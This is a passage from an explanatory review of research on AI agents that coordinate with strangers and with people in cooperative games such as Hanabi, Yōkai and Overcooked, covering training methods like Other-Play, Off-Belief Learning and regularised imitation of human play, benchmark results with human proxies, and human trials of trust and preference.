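If a large bonus keeps the partner's choices close to random, options 1 and 2 each score about (2 − 2 + 1)/3 = 1/3 on average, while option 3 always scores 1. Both players therefore come to favour option 3. After training, the researchers remove the remaining randomness by having each player always make its most likely choice, so both choose option 3 and score 1.

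Forkel and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP has a threshold for α above which training leads to the same policy from any starting point. That policy also treats symmetrical options alike, without anyone having to list the symmetries. The proof covers an idealised learner that stores separate values for every situation and improves in infinitely small, exact steps. An earlier version of the paper extended the result to ordinary training with noisy steps, but they found a mistake in that part and now offer it as a conjecture.

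The effect was very large in Hanabi. The table compares agents trained with α = 0.01 to agents trained with α = 0.05 (0.08 for five players). Each setting used a standard learning method and four or five training runs.

| Players | Low bonus, self-play | Low bonus, cross-play | High bonus, self-play | High bonus, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| Three | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
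| Four | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| Five | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

A different network design reduced the five-player gap to 0.14 points (23.73 against 23.59). The two-player cross-play score is slightly higher than the 24.30 that Forkel's team got from six levels of Off-Belief Learning, and each agent took around 40 hours to train, compared with more than 240.

The random moves that weakened earlier Hanabi learners' signals probably help here, because they also make private conventions less worth learning.

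But the same randomness can rule out good cooperation. Forkel and colleagues tried a version of the cat-and-dog game in which Alice and Bob lose 8 points if Alice removes the barrier. With a reliable partner, removing it is still her best option, because 10 − 8 = 2 points is more than the 1 point for ending the game. If Bob guesses correctly with probability *p*, the pair averages 20*p* − 18 points, so he has to be right more than 95% of the time for removing the barrier to be worthwhile. In training with enough entropy to make separate runs compatible, he was not that reliable, and Alice learned to end the game. When they lost only 3 points for removing the barrier, Bob had to be right more than 70% of the time, and the method found the best solution.

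### Does it work outside Hanabi?

Researchers developed and compared these methods mostly on Hanabi, so high scores might reflect features of that game. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) tests them on Yōkai, a cooperative card game in which players try to group face-down cards by colour. The paper's simplest version has nine cards in three colours.

On each turn, a player secretly looks at two cards and moves one. The player then either turns over a hint card or places a face-up hint card on one of the nine cards. A hint card can show several colours, and players may place it on a card of a colour it doesn't show. At the start of a turn, a player may end the game instead. If every colour is grouped, the team earns extra points for unused hint cards. Otherwise, it loses. With two players, a team that never ends early and places every hint correctly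 scores only 4, so a high score depends on judging when both partners have done enough.

The researchers trained 12 agents with each method. To separate cooperation from memory, they kept showing agents the colours of cards they had already seen. These are the two-player averages:

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| High entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 |
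| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |

All three methods beat ordinary self-play in cross-play, but none came close to the best self-play score. Five people averaged a score of 5.7 over 25 games without the memory aid, though Ruhdorfer and colleagues offer this only as a rough illustration.

They conclude that the methods rank in the reverse of their Hanabi order. The evidence that Off-Belief Learning does worse than Other-Play here is strong. The order of Other-Play and high entropy is much less certain, because the high-entropy average has a standard error of 0.8. The Other-Play agents also used a fairly large entropy bonus, and with a small one they averaged only 1.1 in cross-play.

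Experiments with Yōkai also show that an incomplete list of symmetries can make Other-Play less effective. The game's layout can be rotated as well as recoloured. Agents trained with colour swaps alone, as in Hanabi, scored 7.6 in self-play and 2.1 in cross-play. Agents trained with rotations alone scored 4.8 in cross-play, the same as those trained with both. A designer who forgot the rotations could not have detected the problem from the excellent self-play scores.

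Off-Belief Learning is harder to use in Yōkai than in two-player Hanabi because it has to simulate play until the same player moves again, which takes eight moves instead of two. With three players, high-entropy agents learned to end the game immediately and averaged 0.9. Ordinary self-play agents in the same version scored 7.8 with copies of themselves but 0.2 with separately trained partners, so they could learn the game but not how to play it with strangers. Harder versions are less useful for studying partnerships because agents fail at them even with copies of themselves.

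### What may designers agree on beforehand?

Treutlein and colleagues made the more basic objection that zero-shot coordination was poorly defined. Hu and colleagues had argued that Other-Play is the best method for designers who share a training method but no labels. Their argument assumes that Other-Play has only one best solution, but Treutlein and colleagues found a game in which it has two.

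In this game, two players each pull one of two identical levers, twice. They gain a point each time they match and lose a point each time they don't. After the first round, each sees which lever the other pulled. They can only match by luck in the first round, but if they do, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching to the other lever.

Either plan scores 0.5 on average when both players follow it. The first round averages 0. Half of all pairs match in that round and gain 1 in the second, while the other half choose at random again and average 0. If one player repeats and the other switches, they lose 1 in the second round whenever they matched in the first, so they average −0.5. Relabelling the levers cannot remove this conflict, because "repeat" and "switch" mean the same thing whatever the levers are called. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, separate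 training runs learned incompatible plans.

They could fix this by giving every designer the same rule for choosing among equally good policies. A neural network with fixed random weights scored each policy, and each designer kept the one with the highest score. They proved that Other-Play combined with such a rule is optimal for the problem as they had formalised it. But designers who share a random scoring rule have agreed on an arbitrary convention in advance, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to exclude.

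Treutlein and colleagues therefore proposed that designers share only high-level ideas and write their own code, without agreeing on random seeds or settings. They admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague. "Repeat what worked" might count as a natural preference for simplicity, while a random scoring network clearly doesn't.

Methods with a unique solution seem to avoid this difficulty, but their designers still have to agree on some settings. With Off-Belief Learning, they must use the same starting policy and number of levels. Forkel and colleagues found that high-entropy agents trained with different values of α were almost perfectly compatible only when both values were high and close together.

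Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether smaller differences in code matter. They wrote 22 versions of Other-Play for Yōkai, varying details such as the type of network and how the learning rate changed during training, and ran each version eight times. They kept the 11 versions whose agents scored at least 5 with copies of themselves. These agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions.

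This is good evidence that shared code alone doesn't make the usual cross-play test misleading. It is weaker evidence about agents built by independent designers, since one team chose all the variations and no variation changed the list of symmetries. Wolski and colleagues also tested only one game and one cooperation method.

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a game in which two players must pick the same card without communicating explicitly. If the cards are interchangeable, agents that treat them all alike can only guess, even if they agree perfectly on a method. People would look at the card they intend to pick and watch where their partner looks until they settle on the same one. The paper's method, MATE, trains agents to use each other's attention in this way, so they can reach an agreement during the game and don't need one beforehand.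 It outperformed the methods it was compared with in the card game and in two established tests of cooperation.

### Partners trained by other methods

Cross-play between agents trained by the same method is also weak evidence of how they play with anyone else. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) paired Off-Belief agents with Hanabi agents trained through ordinary self-play. The Off-Belief agents did well with each other but poorly with these partners.

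The researchers then let agents keep learning with five fixed partners, to see how quickly they would adapt. They measured *adaptation regret*, which adds up the gap between the best possible score and the actual score over every game played:

regret after N games = N × best possible score − total score so far

An agent keeps its regret low by starting well or by improving quickly. All the methods needed millions of games to adapt well, while the ad hoc task in "The Hanabi Challenge" gives an agent ten of its teammates' games to learn from. Agents trained by independent Q-learning, a basic method that treats the partner as part of the world, often adapted as fast as Off-Belief agents at first, but the Off-Belief agents eventually scored higher.

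A defender of zero-shot coordination can reply that its methods were never meant to work with such partners. The self-play agents had private conventions, and no newcomer could guess them all. Nekoei and colleagues accept that expecting one agent to play well with every expert at first meeting may be unreasonable, which is why they want agents that learn quickly. None of the agents they tested was designed to learn quickly, so their results don't show how fast an agent built for that could adapt.

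Off-Belief Learning does not help an agent that has to join people who already share conventions. Level-4 Off-Belief agents averaged 23.76 points with each other, but only 16.76 with a program trained to imitate human players.

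## Can an agent learn the conventions people already use?

An agent that joins experienced Hanabi players has to learn what their hints mean, and it could learn this from records of their games. Researchers have used these records to train programs that copy people, to train partners for those copies, and to keep agents close to human play while they practise. The last two methods work well with about 100,000 two-player games. With only 1,000, they do worse than Off-Belief Learning, which uses no human games. Most of this evidence comes from tests with programs that imitate one community of players.

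### Copying people's moves

*Behavioural cloning* trains a model to predict the moves people made in recorded games. The model receives what a player could see on each turn, and training raises the probability it gives to the player's actual move. During a game, the trained model plays the move it gives the highest probability.

This works until the clone reaches a position unlike those in its training games. Suppose it plays a useless card early and loses a life. Good players rarely do that, so the records contain few examples of what to do next, and the clone is more likely to make another mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes how such errors can add up. If a clone goes wrong with probability ε on each of H moves, it makes about εH mistakes per game. In the worst case, each mistake spoils all the remaining moves, so the loss can grow in proportion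 to εH², and doubling the length of a game can quadruple it.

One remedy, called DAgger, is to ask an expert what to do in positions the learner itself has reached. According to *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), this can make the loss grow in proportion to H instead of H². It doesn't help in every problem, though, and recorded games alone aren't enough for it, because they don't show what an expert would do in new positions.

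Hanabi clones play much worse than the people they copy. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained clones on 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games, in which people averaged 23.09 and 22.94 points respectively. When playing with copies of themselves, the two-player clones averaged about 19 points and scored zero in 11% to 18% of games. The three-player clones averaged 5 to 7 points and scored zero in about 71%. The two-player clones still predicted about two-thirds of people's moves in games not used in training. Many of their other predictions may also have been reasonable moves, but a few bad moves are enough to lose a game.

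With less data, cloning can fail completely. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) trained a clone on 1,700 two-player games, and it scored zero in every game it played with a copy of itself.

### Training a partner for a clone

A clone that plays badly can still be a useful practice partner. To train a *best response*, researchers keep the clone's policy fixed and let a new agent learn the policy π that maximises the pair's expected score, J(π, π_clone). *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) established this approach in the cooking game Overcooked. Lockhart and colleagues trained their compatible bridge agent in a similar way.

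If the clone copied people perfectly, the best response to it would also be the best partner for them. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, describe two problems with imperfect clones. First, the clone has no sensible response to hints that people never give. The agent may discover that one of these hints happens to make the clone play the right card, and come to rely on it even though it would baffle a person. Second, clones tend to play worse than the average person in their training data, so the agent gets little practice with strong partners.

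To get stronger practice partners, Hu and colleagues used search to improve the clone's moves, trained a new model on the resulting games, and repeated the process. In every round, they kept the play close to the original clone's. Varying how close it had to stay gave them models of different skill, which averaged between 21.81 and 22.66 points in self-play, compared with 19.72 for the clone.

### A penalty for leaving human play

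A penalty for unusual moves can discourage strange hints. When Hu and colleagues trained their best response, it chose the move with the highest value of:

Q(a) + λ log π_clone(a)

Here Q(a) is the expected score after move *a*, and π_clone(a) is the probability that the clone would make that move. Suppose the clone gives an ordinary hint a probability of 0.5 and a strange one 0.01. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by about 3.9, so if λ is 0.1, the agent uses the strange hint only if it expects to score at least about 0.39 points more than with the ordinary one. A larger λ keeps the agent closer to human play.

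Dizdarević and colleagues instead started with a clone and improved it through self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the original. Their training minimises a combined objective:

loss = (1 − λ) × game loss + λ × D(clone ‖ agent)

The game loss comes from a standard reinforcement learning method and pushes the agent towards higher scores. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the agent's choices are from the clone's:

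D(clone ‖ agent) = sum over moves *a* of clone(a) × log [clone(a) / agent(a)]

Suppose that in some position the clone gives a red hint 80% of the time and discards 20% of the time. An agent that does each half the time has a divergence of 0.19. If it gives the hint only 10% of the time, the divergence rises to 1.36. The weight λ sets the balance between scoring well and playing like the clone, from 0, where only the score matters, to 1, where the agent only copies.

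To see what λ does, the researchers trained several two-player agents from the same clone. The table shows results from 5,000 self-play games per agent and how often each agent predicted people's moves in other games.

| λ | Perfect games | Games scoring zero | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 143 | 0 | 33% |
| 0.01 | 247 | 0 | 43% |
| 0.08 | 1,351 | 0 | 57% |
| 0.13 | 1,599 | 0 | 61% |
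| 0.20 | 1,821 | 0 | 63% |
| 0.30 | 1,564 | 3 | 66% |
| 0.70 | 1,166 | 113 | 67% |

The agent with λ = 0.13 had the highest average score, 23.42, compared with 19.53 for the clone. The agents with λ at 0 and 0.01 also beat the clone in self-play, but they played badly with the clone as their partner. Although they started from human play, practice without a large enough penalty led them to different conventions.

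### A standard test with human proxies

Trials with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so researchers often test agents with a *human proxy*, a program trained on human games that stands in for a person. Dizdarević and colleagues used their combined objective to build four proxies, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. These are the partners in the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge.

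All the training games came from hanab.live, an online Hanabi site. The researchers released 3,079 of them, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three, and kept the rest private along with the proxies. Entrants must register their experiment in advance and then get one run of 1,000 test games for each team size. The small public dataset is meant to encourage methods that need few human games, and the private proxies make it harder to tailor an agent to the test.

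The proxies are much more reliable than the clones they started from. In self-play, the two proxies for two-player games averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points, and the two for three-player games averaged 20.88 and 21.21. All four scored zero in fewer than 0.4% of games.

The researchers also checked whether the proxies still played like people:

- **Playing with clones.** The clones generally scored higher with proxies than with copies of themselves, which suggests that the proxies had kept the clones' conventions.
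- **Predicting moves.** In unseen two-player games, a proxy's most likely move matched the person's 63% of the time, a little less often than the clones' did. The person's move was among the proxy's top four choices 95% of the time. With three players, the proxies' most likely move was right only 43% to 44% of the time.
- **Overall habits.** The two-player proxies gave hints on 45% to 48% of the turns when they could, compared with 47% for people. They also knew about as much as people did about the cards they played.
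- **Reading a game.** In one game that the researchers analysed move by move, the proxies followed the H-Group's conventions on 88% of moves.

The comparison of habits is weak evidence, because an agent that swapped the meanings of colour and rank hints could get the same figures. Move prediction is a stricter test, but an average over all moves is a poor measure of whether an agent has learned rare conventions.

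### What the scores show

The table gives average scores with the proxies and leaves out the entries from a language model. Fictitious co-play trains one agent to partner many self-play agents, here 36 agents at four stages of training. Regularised self-play also produced the proxies, but the version in the table used much less data.

| Agent | Human games per team size | Two players | Two-player median | Three players |
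|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 | – |
| Best response to a clone | 1,000 | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 |
| Regularised self-play | 1,000 | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 |
| Plain self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 |
| Behavioural cloning | 1,000 | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 |
| Best response to a clone | Full dataset | 22.59 | 23 | 18.80 |
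| The proxies themselves | Full dataset | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 |

With two players, Off-Belief Learning came within two points of the proxies' own score without using any human games. The 1.63-point gap between it and the best response is unlikely to be due to lucky deals. Scores range from 0 to 25, so the standard error of an average over 1,000 games cannot exceed 0.4. But the comparison involves only one trained agent per method, and the best response used a simpler network with no memory of earlier turns, so the result doesn't show that Off-Belief Learning is always better than learning from 1,000 human games.

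Off-Belief Learning also scores well above the 16.76 it averaged with an earlier imitation of human players, perhaps partly because the proxies make fewer mistakes than a plain clone.

Another likely reason is that Off-Belief agents and hanab.live players share an important convention. Both evidently treat a colour hint as a sign that the card is playable, although the agents had never seen a human game. Fukushima and Puphal looked at cards that were played immediately after a colour hint pointed them out, and calculated each play's chance of failure from the literal hints and visible cards alone. People failed 40.9 percentage points less often than calculated, and level-5 Off-Belief agents 40.3 points less often.

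Other-Play's median score of 19 is well above its mean of 13.91, which suggests that it often cooperated well but also lost many games completely. Training with relabelled colours does not teach an agent which of the remaining conventions people use.

The clone trained on 1,000 games was the worst partner, but it predicted human moves better than the other small-data agents. In two-player games, it predicted 46% of moves correctly. The best response predicted 25% but scored 17 points more with the proxies. An agent can therefore be a good partner without playing as a person would, as long as it responds well to what its partner does.

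With the full dataset, the best response's score rose from 19.41 to 22.59, almost level with the proxies. This suggests that the method works, and that 1,000 games are too few to produce a good clone. However, the clone trained on the full dataset had learned from the same games as the proxies, so the agent had practised with a partner very similar to the ones it was tested with. It might score lower with people.

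Three-player games are harder. The full dataset raised the best response's score from 11.89 to 18.80, still two points below the proxies. This may be because the three-player clones are weak, and an agent can learn little from a partner that keeps losing. With 1,000 games, regularised self-play did better than the best response, whereas in two-player games the best response did better. The researchers had no three-player Off-Belief agent to test.

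The project's blog, AH2AC2, lists only these initial results and directs readers to the challenge's website for current standings. Later entries may have beaten the scores above.

### How human are the proxies?

All the games used to build the proxies follow the H-Group's conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that this still allows plenty of variety, because the H-Group teaches a collection of techniques that players combine in different ways. But that variety is all within one system, so tests with the proxies can't show how an agent would do with a family playing for the first time, or with a group that uses rank hints to mean "play this".

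Two studies show how much players on hanab.live rely on what they have been taught. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, found that cards played in human pairs failed 26.2 percentage points less often than expected from the literal meaning of the hints. They warn that the site's games are not a sample of casual play. Fukushima and Puphal found a difference of 22.1 points even among pairs who had played together only once and appeared in few other games, which suggests that these players knew a common system before they met.

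The challenge's data also leaves out the teams that failed. None of its released games scored below 13, and the two-player games averaged 23.37. The 425 hanab.live games that Fukushima and Puphal studied included teams that lost all their lives, and averaged 18.52. So "human" in the challenge means something closer to H-Group players in games that went fairly well.

Rare conventions such as the finesse may be missing from the proxies too. When people played an unhinted card straight after a colour hint about another card, only 5.7% of the plays failed, compared with the 69.6% expected from the literal information alone. Fukushima and Puphal's clone of human play had learned to play cards after colour hints, but its plays after hints about other cards did no better than the literal information predicted. A clone trained on a similar amount of data from Off-Belief agents kept most of those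 agents' conventions, so cloning seems to lose the conventions that rarely appear in the training data.

One weakness of this test is that the clone's partner was a level-5 Off-Belief agent, which hardly ever uses the finesse. So even a clone that had learned the convention perfectly could have read a finesse into an ordinary hint and played the wrong card. The study also did not test the challenge's own proxies, which learned from far more games, then improved through practice, and may have kept the finesse.

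*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found a similar problem in the video game Overcooked. It compared the paths that people and learned models of people took through the game's kitchens, and the models did not cover the full range of human behaviour.

The proxies also had not played with people when the challenge appeared. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate test would compare how well people play with a proxy and with another person. Until someone runs that test, a high score shows that an agent can cooperate with the four proxies, but only suggests that it could cooperate with the players they imitate.

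### Choosing a convention with a written instruction

Partners often tell each other which convention to use. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) introduces a training method that needs no recorded games and lets a person tell an agent which convention to use.

The first test was a game with five balls, each worth plus or minus one point. Alice can see the values but can only say a number from 1 to 5. Bob can't see them, and on each turn he either picks a ball or ends the game. After he picks a ball, it goes back with a value of minus one. The natural convention is for Bob to pick the ball Alice names and to stop when she repeats a number. Ordinary training found other conventions that scored just as well but would make little sense to a person. When Bob's instruction was "I should select the same number as my partner", all ten training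 runs produced the natural convention. The instruction doesn't cover when to stop, so the agents learned that through practice.

For Hanabi, they wrote two instructions. One told the agent to play cards that its partner pointed out by colour, and the other to play cards pointed out by rank. A language model, GPT-3.5, received the instruction and a description of the partner's last move, and answered questions such as "Should I play my card at position A?" Its answers gave each move a probability p(a). During training, the agent then chose the move with the highest value of:

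Q(a) + λ log p(a)

This is the same formula as before, with the language model in place of the clone. A move that got a "yes" had about 2.7 times the probability of one that got a "no", so the logarithm of its probability was higher by 1. λ started at 0.15, so a "yes" initially added only 0.15 points relative to a "no", and Hu and Sadigh halved λ at regular intervals. Such a small bonus can decide between two conventions that score about equally well, but it can't make up for a much worse move.

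The agents learned the conventions in their instructions with almost no loss of skill. In self-play, the colour agent averaged 23.78 and the rank agent 23.92, compared with 23.96 for an agent trained the same way without an instruction.

Ten people then each played three games in random order: one with the ordinary agent, one with an instructed agent whose instruction they had not seen, and one with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction.

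| Partner | Average score | Standard error | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 9.80 | 3.35 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden | 7.80 | 3.23 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown | 18.70 | 2.18 | 1 of 10 |

With only ten games per row, the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the gap of almost 11 points is too large to dismiss as chance. The benefit came from telling people the convention, since the instructed agents were no better than the ordinary one when people didn't know it. The trial didn't test how people would do if they were told the ordinary agent's habits, so it's unclear how much of the benefit required the new training method. Those habits would have been harder to sum up in a sentence, because the ordinary agent used both colour and rank hints to point out playable cards.

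The agent also has to be given the convention before it trains. Hu and Sadigh tried adding the language model's preferences to an ordinary agent after it had been trained, to help it play with the instructed agents, but its average score with them rose by less than 0.2 points. A person who wanted to change the convention would therefore have to retrain the agent.

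## What happens when people play with these agents?

People score higher with an agent trained to cooperate with strangers than with an ordinary self-play agent, but they don't always like the agents they score well with. Only a few Hanabi trials have tested this, and in most of them each person played one to three scored games with each agent. The trials also differ in who took part and how they scored failed games, so their averages can't be compared directly.

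### The first trial of Other-Play

For the Other-Play paper, Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order, without knowing anything about either. Two people played each deck, one with each agent, so an easy or impossible shuffle affected both agents alike.

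| Partner | Average score | Standard error | Teams that lost all their lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play agent | 15.75 | 1.23 | 9 of 20 |
| Self-play agent | 9.15 | 1.18 | 17 of 20 |

The Other-Play agent's team scored higher on 15 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three. If the agents were equally good partners, a result at least this favourable to Other-Play would come up about four times in a thousand.

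These averages include points from teams that lost all their lives. Under the zero-score rule, the self-play agent could not have averaged more than 3.75, even if its three surviving teams had all scored 25. The Other-Play agent could not have averaged more than 13.75. The Other-Play agent was clearly the better partner, but nearly half its teams still lost all their lives.

The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 when paired with agents from other training runs that differed only in their random seed. Despite this high cross-play score, it was not a good partner for people.

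### Agents and human experts as partners for strangers

In 2022, Hu and colleagues tested two agents that had learned from about 235,000 games on Board Game Arena. One was an ordinary best response to a clone of human play. The other, piKL3, was trained with stronger models of people and a penalty for unusual moves. It also searched during the game, mainly to avoid disastrous moves in unfamiliar positions.

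The researchers recruited 56 people through game forums, social media and advertisements. Each played one game with each agent and one with a human expert who had spent more than 500 hours on Hanabi. The order was random, chat was off, and every player had a random username. The agents paused before moving so that their speed would not reveal them as AI. A team that lost all its lives scored zero. The table gives average scores with standard errors, and the players rated their own skill.

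| Players | Number | With a human expert | With the best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56 | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners | 17 | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate | 23 | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts | 14 | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

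Hu and colleagues conclude that their agent outperformed human experts as a partner for strangers, but the evidence is modest. The agent's lead of 2.64 points is only about 1.4 times its standard error, by a rough calculation that doesn't account for the same people playing with every partner.

Experts averaged 23.14 with each other, about four points more than with the better agent. The researchers suggest that experts know a few established sets of conventions and quickly recognise which one a partner is using. These players mostly use other sites, so the agents had trained on few of their games. But experts averaged only 9.12 with beginners. People can also fail with strangers, because a hint that depends on a clever inference doesn't help a partner who doesn't make it.

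In a second trial, each expert played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents and knowing which one they were playing with. Experts averaged 22.23 points over 113 games with piKL3, with perfect scores in 32% of them, and 21.21 points over 111 games with the best response, with perfect scores in 23%. If the agents were equally good, piKL3 would lead by this much about 10% of the time on average score and 6% of the time on perfect games. The true uncertainty may be larger because each expert could contribute many games.

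### When the score and the preference disagree

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) recorded scores and asked people what they thought of their partners. They compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, which follows hand-written conventions. They expected Other-Play to score higher and people to prefer it, because its training was designed for unfamiliar partners and SmartBot's rules were not.

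Twenty-nine adults took part. After a practice game, each played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. The researchers balanced the order across participants. After every game, people rated 12 statements, such as "I do not trust the agent," on a seven-point scale. At the end, they compared the two agents directly.

The scores showed no significant difference between the agents. If the agents were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise about 71% of the time. But scores varied so much that a trial of 29 people could still have missed a moderate difference. One person's totals over three games differed by 57 points between the agents. The researchers also didn't control which decks people received.

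The preferences were much clearer. In the final comparison, people:

- preferred playing with SmartBot;
- trusted it more and found it more reliable;
- understood it better and felt that it understood them better;
- thought it was the better player and had a better understanding of the game.

All these differences were statistically significant. Only mental workload showed no clear difference.

The dislike of Other-Play came mainly from experienced players. The 19 people who rated their own experience above five out of seven scored Other-Play much lower on teamwork, comfort and understanding than the other ten did. The two groups' ratings of SmartBot did not differ significantly.

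Three people scored 24 in at least one game with Other-Play, one point short of a perfect score. All three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot, even though their totals over three games with each agent were higher with Other-Play: 57 to 28, 68 to 48, and 70 to 35.

A score depends on the deck and on both players, so it's a noisy measure of how good a partner was. People also notice particular moments, such as when an agent ignored several hints and one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." An agent can ignore hints and still score well by playing other cards it is sure about. In post-game answers, higher scores went with slightly more agreement that the team was playing well, but not with better ratings of the agent's own play.

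### What people dislike in a partner

A much larger trial gives a different picture of learned agents. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people each play four games with one agent and four with another. They excluded the first game of each set from the analysis. The trial used eight agents, including one that moved at random. Participants earned a dollar for each point of their average score. The researchers combined six answers, on topics such as trust, predictability and mutual understanding, into one teamwork rating.

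Agents trained with Off-Belief Learning received some of the highest ratings, so people don't simply dislike learned agents. SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings, whereas participants in the 2021 study strongly preferred SmartBot. One possible reason is that most of the 2021 participants were experienced players, while the newer participants came largely from a general subject pool. The less experienced players in 2021 also rated the two agents about equally.

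With the random agent excluded, the correlation between a team's score and its teamwork rating was 0.20, so a linear fit would explain only about 4% of the variation in ratings. An agent's average score with agents trained by the same method had a similar correlation with the ratings, at 0.23. Its average score with a wider pool of other programs had no significant correlation with them.

Obvious mistakes seemed to matter more. The researchers estimated that a 1% increase in how often an agent discarded cards it knew were playable would lower its rating by nine points on the 35-point teamwork scale. But apart from the random agent, no agent did this more than 0.5% of the time in games with other programs, so the estimate goes beyond the observed range. There were also only seven agents, which differed in many other ways, so we can't tell whether these discards caused the low ratings.

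People could press a button to mark their partner's last move as questionable, and their presses give more direct evidence. Of the presses after an agent played a card, 43% were for a card the agent had enough information to know was unplayable. Of the presses after a discard, 13% were for a card the agent should have known was playable. The remaining presses must have had other causes, and a clash of conventions is an obvious candidate.

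*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents with a human partner. Ninety-four students played two games each with another person, a rule-based agent called Piers, and a learned agent called Rainbow. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the person's cooperativity at 4.1, the rule-based agent's at 3.7 and the learned agent's at 2.4.

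Students knew whether each partner had been a person or a program when they gave their ratings, so their attitudes towards machines may have influenced the small gap between the person and Piers. Those attitudes cannot easily explain the much larger gap between the two programs. However, the learned agent had trained only with Piers, so it does not represent learned agents in general well.

### When partners can see everything

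Unlike partners in a card game, both players in the cooking game Overcooked can see everything, though they still have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way. Carroll and colleagues found in 2019 that self-play agents still failed when they played it with people, as Fukushima and colleagues note. Hidden information is therefore not the only reason these agents have trouble playing with people.

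Training an agent with many different partners may help less in Hanabi than in Overcooked. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse and colleagues (2021) used fictitious co-play, which trains one agent to partner many others, and the resulting agent worked well with people in Overcooked. Siu and colleagues included a Hanabi agent called Any-Play in their 2025 trial partly because its training is similar. It cooperated well with other programs, but people gave it low ratings. The agents differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but training that prepares an agent for different ways of moving around a kitchen may not teach it what a person means by a colour hint.

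People can also work out a partner's intentions from continuous movement. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, had 96 people play a game in pairs, with one player steering a pedestrian and the other a car towards the same crossing. In the most successful pairs, it was clear early on who would go first. When people played with an agent designed to follow this and two related principles, the pair's total score was 43% higher than that of human pairs. Each player had a separate score and wanted to cross first, so the game was not a pure partnership.

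### When both partners adapt

People learn about their partners as they play. In the 2021 trial by Siu and colleagues, participants scored higher in their second set of three games than in their first, although some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the game. The agents did not learn between games in any of these Hanabi trials, so only the person could adapt from one game to the next.

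Research on other tasks has the same limitation. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of 50 works, found that 23 gave neither side a chance to adapt. People adapted to the AI in 12, the AI adapted to people in eight, and both adapted in only seven. (*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) covers many kinds of work besides games.)

Two partners who both adapt can also fail to coordinate. Suppose a person and an agent have to make the same salad without talking, and the person starts on lettuce while the agent starts on tomato. If each switches to the other's choice next time, they fail again, and they can keep swapping indefinitely. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in a version of Overcooked with three recipes that each need an ingredient from both players.

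Their method first trains a set of partners that adapt to cooks with fixed habits. It then freezes those partners' policies and trains the final agent with them. The partners still respond to what the agent does, but they no longer learn, so they and the agent can't invent a private convention together. The final agents learned when to wait for a partner and when to take the lead.

In a study with 25 people who played repeated rounds, Biswas and colleagues report that these agents succeeded more often than agents trained by other methods, adapted within a round, and seemed more responsive to their partners. This is encouraging, but the task was a choice among three visible recipes. Hanabi partners have to agree on what many different hints mean, including some that come up only once in several games. *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (2025) addresses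 a problem closer to Hanabi's, in which a person and an agent build a shared set of signs by interacting.

### Who misunderstands whom?

A failed partnership could mean that the person misreads the agent, that the agent misreads the person, or that the person has stopped trying to signal. A final score can't distinguish between these. The best evidence about the first comes from games that Markus Eger and colleagues recorded in 2017 and Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed in 2026. In these 2,040 games, 228 people played with three rule-based agents, assigned at random for each game:

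- **Outer** gives hints about playable cards, or hints that add missing information.
- **Intentional** chooses hints according to what it wants the person to do.
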